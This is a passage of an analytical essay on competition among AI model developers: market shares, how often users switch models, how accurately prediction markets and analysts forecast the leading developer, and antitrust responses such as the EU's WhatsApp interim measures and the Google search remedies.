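Which developer leads also depends on whether one counts tokens or money. Nagle and Yue estimate that in one week of September 2025, soon after xAI's rise in tokens, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million on OpenRouter, Google's $831,000 and xAI's $348,000. Google did not overtake Anthropic in spending in 2026 until November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). But by late November, Chinese models had been ahead of all others in tokens for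 30 weeks in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

The lead among open-weight developers kept changing as well. Tunguz writes that DeepSeek lost it to MiniMax and Kimi in late 2025 and early 2026, before models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent reshuffled the market again. By early December 2026, DeepSeek led again. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, its two most popular models processed more tokens in a week than the other eight models in the top ten combined.

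### How many models people and firms use

Customers who use several models can notice when one improves and shift work to it without signing up for anything new. How common this is depends on what one counts.

In the Azure data, the proportion of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But for most of the firms with several models, one model accounted for more than 90% of use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were mainly experimenting with the others. By contrast, in *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found that 82% of 170 active users of AI assistants had used two or more in the previous six months, and 53% had used three or more.

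These results can both be right. Someone who sends 95 questions to ChatGPT and five to Gemini counts as a user of two assistants, even though 95% of their questions go to one. People also have much more time to try something in six months than in one. Awan and colleagues recruited mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and four fifths of their respondents used AI almost every day, so the figure for the general public is probably lower.

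The Azure figures cover only one marketplace, so a firm that used OpenAI's models through Azure and Claude through Amazon would look like a customer with one supplier. The figures also count two versions of GPT as two models, although both come from OpenAI. They therefore show how firms divide their work among models within Azure, but are weak evidence of how many developers those firms buy from.

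Fradkin found more mixing of models within apps. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code both sent large numbers of requests to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models in the same week. But each tool has many users, so it could show this mixture even if each user always used only one model.

People who try several assistants and then rely on one may have been looking for the best, or they may have tried a rival out of curiosity and returned to what they knew. The survey gives some reason to doubt that a large difference in quality brought them back. Respondents' average satisfaction was 3.80 out of 5 with Claude and 3.78 with both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, yet 67% of respondents had used ChatGPT and only about 25% had used each of the other two. However, people rated only the assistants they used, so Claude's average leaves out anyone who avoided it because they expected to dislike it.

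### Where switching is easy and where it is hard

The same developers sell in markets that differ greatly in how much effort switching takes. If quality alone determined use, the leader should change about equally often in all of them.

| Market | What switching takes | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, by tokens | Selecting another model | Anthropic, Google and xAI at different times in 2025, DeepSeek in late 2026 |
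| US business spending on model access (Menlo) | Adapting and retesting software | OpenAI, then Anthropic from 2025 |
| Consumer assistants | Learning another app and leaving past conversations behind | ChatGPT throughout |

The lead changes most often where switching is easiest. The rate of improvement cannot explain this difference, because the models improved at the same pace in all three markets. ChatGPT's rivals may therefore have had better models at times during its long lead. Customers who could judge the models and switch easily moved to those rivals several times.

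It is less clear how much of the difference comes from switching costs, because the customers differ too. OpenRouter's customers can test the code that models write and see the price of every token, while most people use a free assistant and may be unable to check its answers. In Awan and colleagues' survey, ChatGPT users gave its interface as the most important reason for choosing it, so consumers may have stayed because ChatGPT was a better product, even when another developer had a slightly better model.

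Spending on OpenRouter is a useful check, because switching to an expensive model there takes no more effort than switching to a cheap one. Even so, Google trailed Anthropic in spending on the platform for eleven months of 2026. A developer can evidently keep a lead for a long time among well-informed customers who could leave at any moment. The most likely reason is Anthropic's strength in software engineering, the platform's main use.

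Together, these comparisons suggest that quality fairly quickly determines which models experts use for demanding work, and that price determines much of the other use. Early luck could still explain ChatGPT's position, because consumers have weaker reasons to compare models and more to lose by leaving ChatGPT.

### Evidence that people imitate each other

There is little direct evidence that people choose an AI model because others use it. The closest is the survey by Awan and colleagues, in which DeepSeek's users rated recommendations from other people at 4.02 out of 5 as a reason for choosing it, higher than any other reason. Claude's users rated recommendations at 3.71. But a friend who recommends DeepSeek after using it for a month is passing on information about its quality, so someone who follows that advice may be both imitating others and choosing well.

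The survey also found that the 100 people who started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who had used another assistant first rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues think people may become attached to the first assistant they use. If so, ChatGPT's early start would have made people like it more, whatever its quality. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it and dropped out of the comparison. Those who started with another assistant may also have already had unusual needs.

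Most people who switched to another assistant came from ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 who moved to Claude and 18 of the 21 who moved to Gemini. If most people start with ChatGPT, we would expect this pattern even if its users were as loyal as everyone else's, so it doesn't necessarily mean they are more dissatisfied.

Customers can easily see which models are popular. OpenRouter ranks models by the tokens they processed in the past week and shows which are growing fastest, much as Music Lab's second experiment listed songs by downloads. It also gives apps a 1% discount for letting it count their use in the rankings. Use of new models tends to rise rapidly after release and then level off, as one would expect whether customers were following the rankings or had read the news, tested the model and liked it. The rankings can't show which explanation is right, because use determines a model's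 rank whether or not rank also affects use.

Giveaways could provide better evidence, because they raise a model's rank without improving the model. If a free offer went only to users of one coding tool, a researcher could check whether customers who never received the offer began using the model after its rank rose. Any increase among those who did receive it would be harder to interpret, because they might have liked the model when they tried it.

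AI agents that choose products on people's behalf could change how much imitation matters. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, a review by Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), describes early experiments in which such agents concentrated their purchases on a few products and were easier than people to influence with small changes in presentation. An update to the agent's model could also shift market shares substantially. The experiments involved ordinary consumer goods, not AI models. If agents chose AI models in the same way, the market could become very concentrated and still change leader suddenly, because one update would alter millions of choices at once. So far, however, a person or company has usually chosen in advance which model an agent sends its requests to.

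### An experiment that would separate imitation from quality

A marketplace such as OpenRouter could repeat the Music Lab experiment with its new customers. It would randomly assign some to a group that sees models in random order, with prices and benchmark scores but no information about popularity. It would divide the rest among eight separate groups, whose members would also see a ranking based only on earlier choices within their own group. Every ranking would start from zero.

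After several months, the marketplace would compare each developer's share of tokens and spending across the worlds. The group without rankings would show what customers choose when they judge for themselves. Calculating *U* as in Music Lab would show whether the shares differ between worlds by more than chance. Comparing developers as well as models would be important, because a model's lucky advantage matters little if it ends with the next release.

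The experiment would need about 14,000 customers, a small fraction of the more than four million developers that OpenRouter already had in November 2025, according to Nagle and Yue. This estimate assumes that half of new customers would choose the leading developer without a ranking, and that 55% would with one. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 1,600 customers in each of the eight worlds and in the comparison group.

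If the same developer led in all eight worlds and in the group without rankings, imitation within the marketplace would have little effect on who leads. Different leaders in different worlds would mean that even perfect knowledge of the models was not enough to predict the leader. The marketplace could also give randomly chosen customers in every group free credit for a rival's model, as the search-engine researchers paid people to try Bing. Customers who kept using the rival's model after the credit ran out would have avoided it before because they did not know it, rather than because it was worse.

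The worlds could not be completely separate, because customers would still read the same news and talk to colleagues. They would all already know that ChatGPT is popular, so the experiment would underestimate the total effect of imitation. To measure that effect among consumers, a phone maker would have to randomly vary which assistants new owners see first and whether they see how many people use each one.

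## How well the leading developer can be forecast

Nobody has yet run such an experiment, but existing forecasts provide a rougher test. If forecasters regularly named the right developer well in advance, luck could not matter much. Regular failure would mean either that the market is inherently unpredictable or that forecasters lacked information somebody could have had.

### How to score a forecast

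To be scored, a forecast needs a measure, a date and a probability. Contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, supply all three. For example, the contract in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?* paid out on the company whose model had the highest score on Arena's text leaderboard at noon on February 28, 2026. A winning share pays $1, so a price of 74 cents implies a probability of about 74%.

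The usual score for such a forecast is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The score rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

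A forecaster can score well simply because the answer was obvious, so forecasts should be compared with a simple baseline. The natural baseline is persistence, which assumes that today's leader will still lead on the target date. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the company that won Polymarket's contract each month from August 2025 to October 2026. Google won every month through January, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. Over this period, persistence would have predicted the next month's winner correctly 12 times out of 14, but the winner six months ahead only 2 times out of 9.

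| How far ahead | Persistence was right | Brier score if stated with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 of 14 times | 0.14 |
| Three months | 8 of 12 times | 0.33 |
| Six months | 2 of 9 times | 0.78 |

The leader changed only twice in this period, and each change made several of the longer forecasts wrong, so the six-month figure could easily have been much better or worse. Which developer leads also depends on the measure. OpenAI won no months on Arena, although it led Epoch AI's index for most of the time between August 2025 and June 2026.

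### Why developers lead for longer than models

Models that reach the top of Epoch AI's index stay there for a median of about seven weeks. If a leading model has the same chance of losing its place every week, the chance that it still leads after *t* weeks is (1/2)^(*t*/7). After half a year (26 weeks), that chance is about 8%.

A leading developer is likely to stay ahead much longer than a leading model, because only two of the six changes of leading model between August 2025 and June 2026 also changed the leading developer. If a third of all changes do so, a developer's median lead is 21 weeks, three times as long as a model's, and the chance of an unbroken half-year lead rises to 42%.

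A developer can also lose the lead and regain it before the target date. Suppose two developers take the lead from each other at this rate, which means 0.86 changes on average in 26 weeks. The chance that today's leader is in front at the end of the half-year is then

½ × (1 + e^(−2 × 0.86)) = 59%

So with the same turnover of models, the leading model can have an 8% chance of keeping its lead while its developer has a 59% chance of leading half a year later.

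Arena's record shows both effects. Google kept the lead when Gemini 3 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it regained the lead in October 2026 after trailing Anthropic for eight months. Betting on models was harder than betting on companies. Kalshi, a rival of the prediction market Polymarket, offered contracts on named models. Every model it listed lost in July and September 2026, while Polymarket's contract on Anthropic paid out both times.

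### How prediction markets did

The markets' long-range favourites have mostly been wrong. The odds in the first three rows come from Kubinec's *Prediction markets*, and those in the last row come from Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*

| When people bet | Target date | Favourite | Leader on Arena | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | End of 2025 | OpenAI | Google | – |
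| Late December 2025 | End of March 2026 | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 0.55 |
| Late December 2025 | End of June 2026 | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 0.42 |
| May 2026 | End of 2026 | Anthropic, 59% | Google on November 24 | Still open |

Google already led in December 2025, so those bettors were predicting, with some doubt, that it would stay ahead. Their doubt gave them a better score than the 1 they would have received for complete certainty, but a forecast of 50% would have scored better still. They then became more confident in Google. An archived copy of Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025) shows Google at 79% and Anthropic at 3.6% on January 12, 2026, but Anthropic was ahead by the end of February.

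The reverse happened later in the year. In late July, bettors gave Google a 12% chance of leading at the end of December, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. By November 24, Google's models held the top three places on Arena, and its implied chance of winning the November contract was 97% with six days left.

Bettors predict the leading developer more accurately once the likely winning model has been released. Google's odds of leading at the end of 2025 rose above 91% soon after Gemini 3 came out that November, and Google did win. A forecast like this helps someone choosing a supplier for next month, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could have picked the winner before the model existed.

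There is too little data to tell whether the markets are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The two December forecasts were not independent, because a single strong release from Anthropic could defeat both favourites. If they had been independent and correct, both favourites would lose 9% of the time. Testing calibration would take dozens of changes of leader, with odds recorded the same length of time before each target date. Kubinec doubts that the bettors are well informed, because they gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being bought within about a year, even though its valuation made this very difficult.

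### How experts, buyers and developers did

Around the start of 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks five developers on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the use of AI in their own research. Google had the best average rank, 2.0 to Anthropic's 2.6, but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and AI-assisted research, where Anthropic came first. Anthropic overtakes Google if those two factors count at least 1.75 times as much as the others, so the prediction depended on FutureSearch's judgement of how much each factor matters as well as on the rankings.

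FutureSearch's pick of Anthropic was good by several measures. Anthropic led on Arena for eight of the next ten months and took the largest share of business spending in Menlo's survey. But FutureSearch gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. It also defined leadership as the quality of a company's AI systems "broadly construed", without stating a measure, so the forecast can't be checked when rankings disagree. In the autumn, for example, Artificial Analysis ranked an Anthropic model first while Arena ranked a Google one first.

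The leading developer can be hard to forecast even when the measure is clear. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese developer will reach first place on a major leaderboard such as Arena or Artificial Analysis, but gives no probability. Kubinec reports that bettors put the chance of a Chinese model reaching first place above 40% after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but at about 2% by that December. No Chinese developer ranked first on Arena at any of the fifteen month-ends that DeFi Rate lists.

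The executives in Andreessen Horowitz's survey expected little change, with OpenAI's share of their companies' spending on models slipping from about 56% to 53% in 2026. Checking this forecast properly would require a later round of the same survey. Wang and colleagues found that these companies had misjudged even their own budgets, which they control. They had expected to spend an average of $3.9 million on AI applications and spent nearly $6 million.

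Payment records suggest how quickly such an expectation could go out of date. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, counts how many of its customers pay each developer. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), whose author was still hesitant to name a winner, reports that 35.9% paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic in January 2026. By April, Anthropic had closed that gap of 16 percentage points and led by 34.4% to 32.3% (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)). However, The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out that Ramp's customers are mostly American and that its index doesn't measure how much each one spends. The index therefore cannot show that the executives were wrong about spending at large multinational companies.

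Even developers can fail to foresee their own growth. Anthropic aimed to reach $30 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 and got there eight months early, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). The target may have been deliberately cautious, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a forecaster with access to Anthropic's internal figures would still have made large errors.

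### What investors expected from DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices contain forecasts too, because they depend on the profits investors expect. An event study measures how prices move in a short window around a piece of news, usually after subtracting the movement expected without it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares price reactions to two Chinese open-weight models this way, but without subtracting the expected movement.

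| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | – | −35.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |

The overall market fell equally both times, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs and charged a small fraction of what OpenAI did, so investors feared that AI would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Kimi K3 was priced more like a frontier model. It added another strong supplier without making AI much cheaper, and two Chinese developers that sold similar models and had few other businesses lost the most.

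The fear about chips did not come true. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Investors may have been more accurate about Kimi's Chinese rivals, since by September 2026 US businesses were spending far more on Kimi than on Zhipu's GLM.

Neither result proves much about the investors' skill. A share price averages over many possible futures, so a fall can be reasonable even if the feared outcome never happens. If investors came to believe there was a 34% chance that Nvidia was worth half as much, its price should have fallen by 17%, even though the feared outcome would not happen about two times out of three.

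Taboga also warns that other news could have moved prices on the same days. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and in July 2026 investors were already reassessing chip makers while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, which may trade too little to be reliable. The prices reflect expected profits, which can fall because of new competition even if the leading developer stays the same.

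### An upper limit on predicting success

Better forecasters might do better than these, but only up to a point. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to find that point for posts on Twitter. They measured accuracy by the share of the variation in success that a prediction explains. For a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the starting conditions *C*, it is

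*R*² = 1 − E[Var(*S* | *C*)] / Var(*S*)

The fraction on the right is the inherent unpredictability that Music Lab measured, divided by the total variation. *R*² ranges from 0, when the starting conditions determine nothing, to 1, when they determine everything.

The researchers collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to popular websites, and tried to predict how often people would share each tweet. They trained their statistical models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Facts about the content, including how well the same link had done before, explained less than 5% of the variation. Facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained almost 20%. Adding the user's average success with earlier tweets raised this to 42%, or 48% for a subset of tweets with complete information. That average alone explained nearly as much as all the facts together.

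More than half of the variation was still unexplained, which could have been due to luck or missing data. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users in which they knew the exact quality of every post and could release each one 1,000 times from the same user. Perfect knowledge explained 93% of the variation when all posts were equally good, but only 60% when quality varied by 15%.

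Differences in quality made success harder to predict here, probably because the best posts can spread very far, and how far they spread varies enormously. Salganik and colleagues expected the opposite for songs. Small errors in judging quality made prediction harder still. In one version with equally good posts, raising the typical error from 20% to 30% lowered the explained variation from 80% to below 60%.

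These percentages don't apply to AI developers, because a tweet spreads once through a chain of individual decisions, whereas a developer sells to customers who test its products, pay for them and choose again. The finding most likely to apply is that a producer's record predicted success far better than the details of the product. That favours forecasts based on developers' records over those based on the details of particular models. A strong record doesn't necessarily reflect skill, since early luck can also produce a long run of success.

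Martin and colleagues also separate forecasts made before a product appears from those made after seeing its early results, which they call "peeking". The bettors who backed Google after Gemini 3 came out were doing this. Peeking is much more accurate, but it amounts to predicting that a product will keep succeeding because it already is.

### Shocks that no measure of quality contains

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was a letter sent only to Anthropic, and it covered even the company's own foreign employees.

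Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to customers the next day, after being unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

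Customers kept Anthropic's older models throughout, which limited the damage. Anthropic won the Arena contract for June with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 from the winter. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found in mid-July that demand for cheap Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying Anthropic or OpenAI. There may be a slower effect on trust. Simple Model's *Turning Off AI Has Consequences* (2026) quotes an article by Mozilla's technology chief, who argued that buyers everywhere had learned that the best AI "has a shutdown switch".

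A forecaster who predicted a conflict between Anthropic and the government might still have misjudged its effect. The dispute over military use in March brought Claude many new consumers, but the June order cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's best model. Governments can also restrict several developers at once. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in the same period.

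Disputes inside a company can matter even more. A group of senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Nobody could have predicted from tests of OpenAI's models in 2020 that these people would create its strongest rival. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft before he was reinstated a few days later. If they had left, OpenAI could have lost its lead without any change in the quality of GPT-4.

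A developer can also lose customers suddenly because of security failures or shortages of computing power. Taboga mentions an earlier version of Kimi that disclosed a user's résumé to a stranger, and reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

Forecasters can allow for such shocks without knowing which one will come. If each of three leading developers had a 5% chance of a serious disruption each month, the chance of at least one disruption in a year would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. A forecaster who expects a disruption but doesn't know which developer it will hit should give the current leader a lower probability of staying ahead than its record alone would suggest.

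### Contenders, leaders and the length of a lead

The set of contenders has been the easiest to forecast. FutureSearch's top three at the start of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were still the three strongest developers in the autumn. Companies need years to assemble the money, staff and computing power to compete at the frontier, and outsiders can see much of this happening. Membership of the group beyond these three is less certain. FutureSearch's list of five included no Chinese developer, but in July the Chinese model Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's main index. Among open-weight developers, where entry is cheaper, even the main contenders changed within a year.

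The leading developer can be predicted about a month ahead, mostly because little changes in a month. Over half a year, neither assuming that the current leader would stay ahead nor following the betting markets did better than giving a 50% probability every time, though the record is short.

It is even harder to forecast how long a lead will last. Even a forecaster who knew that leading models last a median of seven weeks and face a constant chance of being overtaken could give a new leader only an 80% chance of lasting between one and 23 weeks. For developers, nobody has enough cases to estimate a median. DeFi Rate's record contains only one lead with both a beginning and an end, Anthropic's, which lasted eight months. Google's first lead began before the record does, and its second had not ended by late November.

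## What this means for competition policy

A competition authority has to decide whether to step in even when it cannot tell which developer will win. American and European law allow a firm to be dominant but forbid certain ways of gaining or keeping that position, such as paying phone makers to leave out a rival's product. A developer that came to dominate AI through luck would have broken no law. An authority therefore has to work out what keeps a leader in place, and whether it can safely wait until the answer is clear.

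### The argument for acting early

The clearest official case for haste comes from Teresa Ribera, who oversees competition policy at the European Commission, the EU's executive. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, argued that authorities had sometimes acted too slowly in earlier digital markets, and that dominant firms had become impossible to challenge. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

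- AI markets tend to tip, meaning that one firm takes most of the market and the others stop being serious rivals.
- The firm that wins may not be the best one.
- A market that has tipped is hard to reopen.
- Authorities can do something useful before it tips.

The OECD supports the premise about tipping, with some reservations. It finds that leadership in AI models is contested, but expects growing risks from concentrated inputs, early leads and firms that own several links of the supply chain. The consumer market has become less concentrated since early 2025, while US business spending on model access has become more concentrated. Several firms can survive even where network effects are strong. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube all exist despite Facebook's enormous following. So far the evidence fits a lasting group of about three leaders better than a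 move towards a single leader.

It is harder to test whether the wrong firm might win, because a firm's past success can make its product better. In its appeal in the American search monopoly case, Google says that Apple and Mozilla made it their default search engine because it gave users the best experience, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. But Amit Mehta, the trial judge, wrote that Google's exclusive deals created a gap in scale and then "the quality gap that followed" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). On this view, Google may be the best search engine today partly because of unlawful deals.

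The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues in *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements* that if rivals need Google's data to compete, Google's service must have value beyond its default position. That is true, but it leaves open whether Google got the data through that default position.

American courts can order remedies without answering this question. In a separate case about Google's app store, Google argued that part of the store's network effects came from a lawful head start, so a remedy should not touch them. The appeals court upheld the remedy anyway, because unlawful conduct was among the causes. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) relies on this ruling and questions whether a court could reliably measure how much market share a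 firm owes to its misconduct. An economist would have the same trouble, since no one can rerun the market without the misconduct. No court could ever order a remedy that required someone to separate luck, merit and misconduct exactly.

The search case is also the best evidence on whether a tipped market can reopen, and that evidence is mixed. Legal action was slow. The government sued in October 2020 and the court found Google liable in August 2024, but by late October 2026 the appeals court had not even scheduled oral argument. Meanwhile, chatbots had begun to open the market. They were barely an issue at the 2023 trial, but at the 2025 hearing on remedies an Apple executive testified that AI firms might threaten Google more in the coming years than its existing rivals did. A new technology can reopen a market that the law has failed to open, but regulators can't control when one arrives,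 and Google had led web search for about two decades before chatbots did.

Goldstein and Salib dispute the last premise, that early action does any good. They are answering two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who want governments to consider regulating developers' rates or funding a public alternative now, before a monopolist grows strong enough to resist. If AI developers did gain market power, Goldstein and Salib suggest doing "nothing, at least for now". They draw on research on innovation by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. A firm invests in a better product partly because it expects to earn extra profit until others catch up, which is also the idea behind patents. Rules that remove this profit could leave customers with worse and more expensive models in the long run, and Goldstein and Salib consider controls on price and quality especially harmful.

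This is a good argument against controlling what a developer charges for a better model, particularly while prices are falling fast. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that stops the owner of a messaging app from shutting out other companies' chatbots. The profit from shutting them out rewards the owner for having a popular app and gives nobody a reason to build better AI.

### When waiting costs more than acting

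Early action may hamper innovation, and late action may come after concentration has hardened, as the OECD warns. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the market will tip harmfully if nobody intervenes, and *H* the harm if it does. Early action prevents a share *e* of that harm, late action a smaller share *l*, and either costs *c*. An authority that acts early pays *c* whatever happens. One that waits pays only if the market tips. Acting early is better if

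*p* × (*e* − *l*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The left side is the harm that only early action could have prevented, and the right side is the money wasted on a market that would have been fine without it.

Suppose the harm is 100, early action prevents half of it and late action prevents a fifth. If intervention costs 1, acting early is worthwhile when the chance of harmful tipping exceeds about 3%. If it costs 20, the threshold is 40%. Nobody can reliably estimate this chance for AI. Reasonable people could put it above or below 40%, but few would be confident that it is below 3%. Doubt about where the market is going is therefore a reason to prefer cheap, reversible measures, not a reason to do nothing.

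The cost *c* is easy to underestimate. It includes delayed products, cancelled investments and the damage from decisions that prove wrong. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* describes how the Commission ordered temporary measures in 2001 against IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, and a court suspended them.

### Which remedy fits which cause

Authorities often discuss dominance as if it were one condition. The right response depends on where it comes from.

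| What sustains the leader | Evidence that would point to it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Customers try rivals and come back | Restraint |
| Defaults or tying | Use moves when the default changes | Rules on conduct |
| Switching costs | Customers prefer a rival but stay | Data portability and interoperability |
| Scarce inputs | Good rivals cannot get chips or cloud capacity | Scrutiny of supply and investment deals |
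| Early luck | Equally good rivals stay small for no other visible reason | Measures that favour no particular firm |

Tying means making a customer take one product to get another. Data portability lets people take their data to a new supplier, and interoperability lets one company's product work with another's.

Most leaders owe their position to a mixture of causes. Anthropic's lead in customer spending on model access seems to rest largely on coding, where buyers test what they get, so restraint by regulators is appropriate there. If Anthropic later used that lead to hinder rival coding tools that depend on its models, rules on conduct could address that behaviour without affecting the rest of its business. ChatGPT's position among consumers is harder to explain, because habit, familiarity and a good product could each produce the same market share.

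A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can be useless. Making Google users choose a search engine, for example, moved hardly any of them to Bing, because the effort of changing a setting was not why most of them stayed with Google.

Unpredictability matters most for policies that require an authority to choose whom to support. A government that funds one national developer has to forecast which firm or technology will do well, and past forecasts give little reason for confidence. Regulators can require a phone or messaging app to be open to every assistant without making such a forecast. Ribera counted about 6,700 AI start-ups in Europe, and nobody can say which of them, if any, will matter. Even a neutral rule can have unequal effects, because the chatbot that benefits most is likely to be the one people already know, which is usually ChatGPT.

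### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Until early 2026, people could use ChatGPT and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms to ban every general-purpose assistant except its own Meta AI from January 15, 2026. Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), decided that the ban appeared to be an abuse of dominance and that the conditions for temporary measures in Italy were met. The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. In March 2026, Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the EU competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said was too high for competitors to sustain.

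On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms within five working days. The order is an interim measure, which applies until the Commission's investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta faces a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover if it disobeys. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), such an order requires an apparent breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. *Reaching tipping point*, a review by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that the Commission had used this power only once since gaining it in 2004, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

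Meta objects that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the strain on its systems justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments in the full decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The main investigation has no deadline.

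There is little evidence that Meta's ban would have tipped the market. In the United States, the reach of Meta's apps has not brought Meta AI close to ChatGPT. WhatsApp is more central to daily life in much of Europe, so the risk may be greater there. The order is defensible because it imposes little burden. It requires no new technology and restores terms that Meta had chosen for itself.

If a platform owner learns that it cannot withdraw access once it has granted it, it may refuse to grant access in the future. The Commission does not mention this drawback in its announcements.

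### AI products in the Google search case

The American case began as a dispute about search engines, but its remedies now cover chatbots. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), signed in December, applies to any generative AI product if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. That includes ChatGPT and Gemini, but probably not a tool that only writes code.

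The judgment restricts how Google may distribute Gemini in the United States. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store, or pay them to keep rival assistants off their devices. It may still pay for Gemini to be the default, but only under contracts that last no longer than a year.

The one-year limit on default contracts suits a market in which it is hard to predict who will lead. It stops a developer that is briefly ahead when the contracts come up from securing five years as the default, and it did not require the court to guess who would be ahead next. A year is still long compared with the time a typical model stays in the lead.

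Google must also share some of the data it gained through its dominance in search. Qualified competitors, including AI developers, can buy data about the web pages in Google's index and certain data on how people search, at the marginal cost of supplying it. They can also show Google's results to their users for up to five years. Each competitor may do this for at most 40% of its American queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that.

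The falling limit partly answers AEI's worry that rivals will rely on Google's work instead of investing in their own. AEI's other practical concern is harder to address. Search data can contain very private information, and removing more of it makes the remaining data less useful. The judgment leaves the government plaintiffs, advised by a technical committee, to decide how to balance privacy against usefulness.

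In September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided that Google could keep its Chrome browser because it had not used Chrome to impose any illegal restraint. The court also refused to ban payments for default placement, since losing that money could severely harm some of the companies that receive it. Its final judgment did not require Google to offer users a choice screen, a menu on which people must pick a product.

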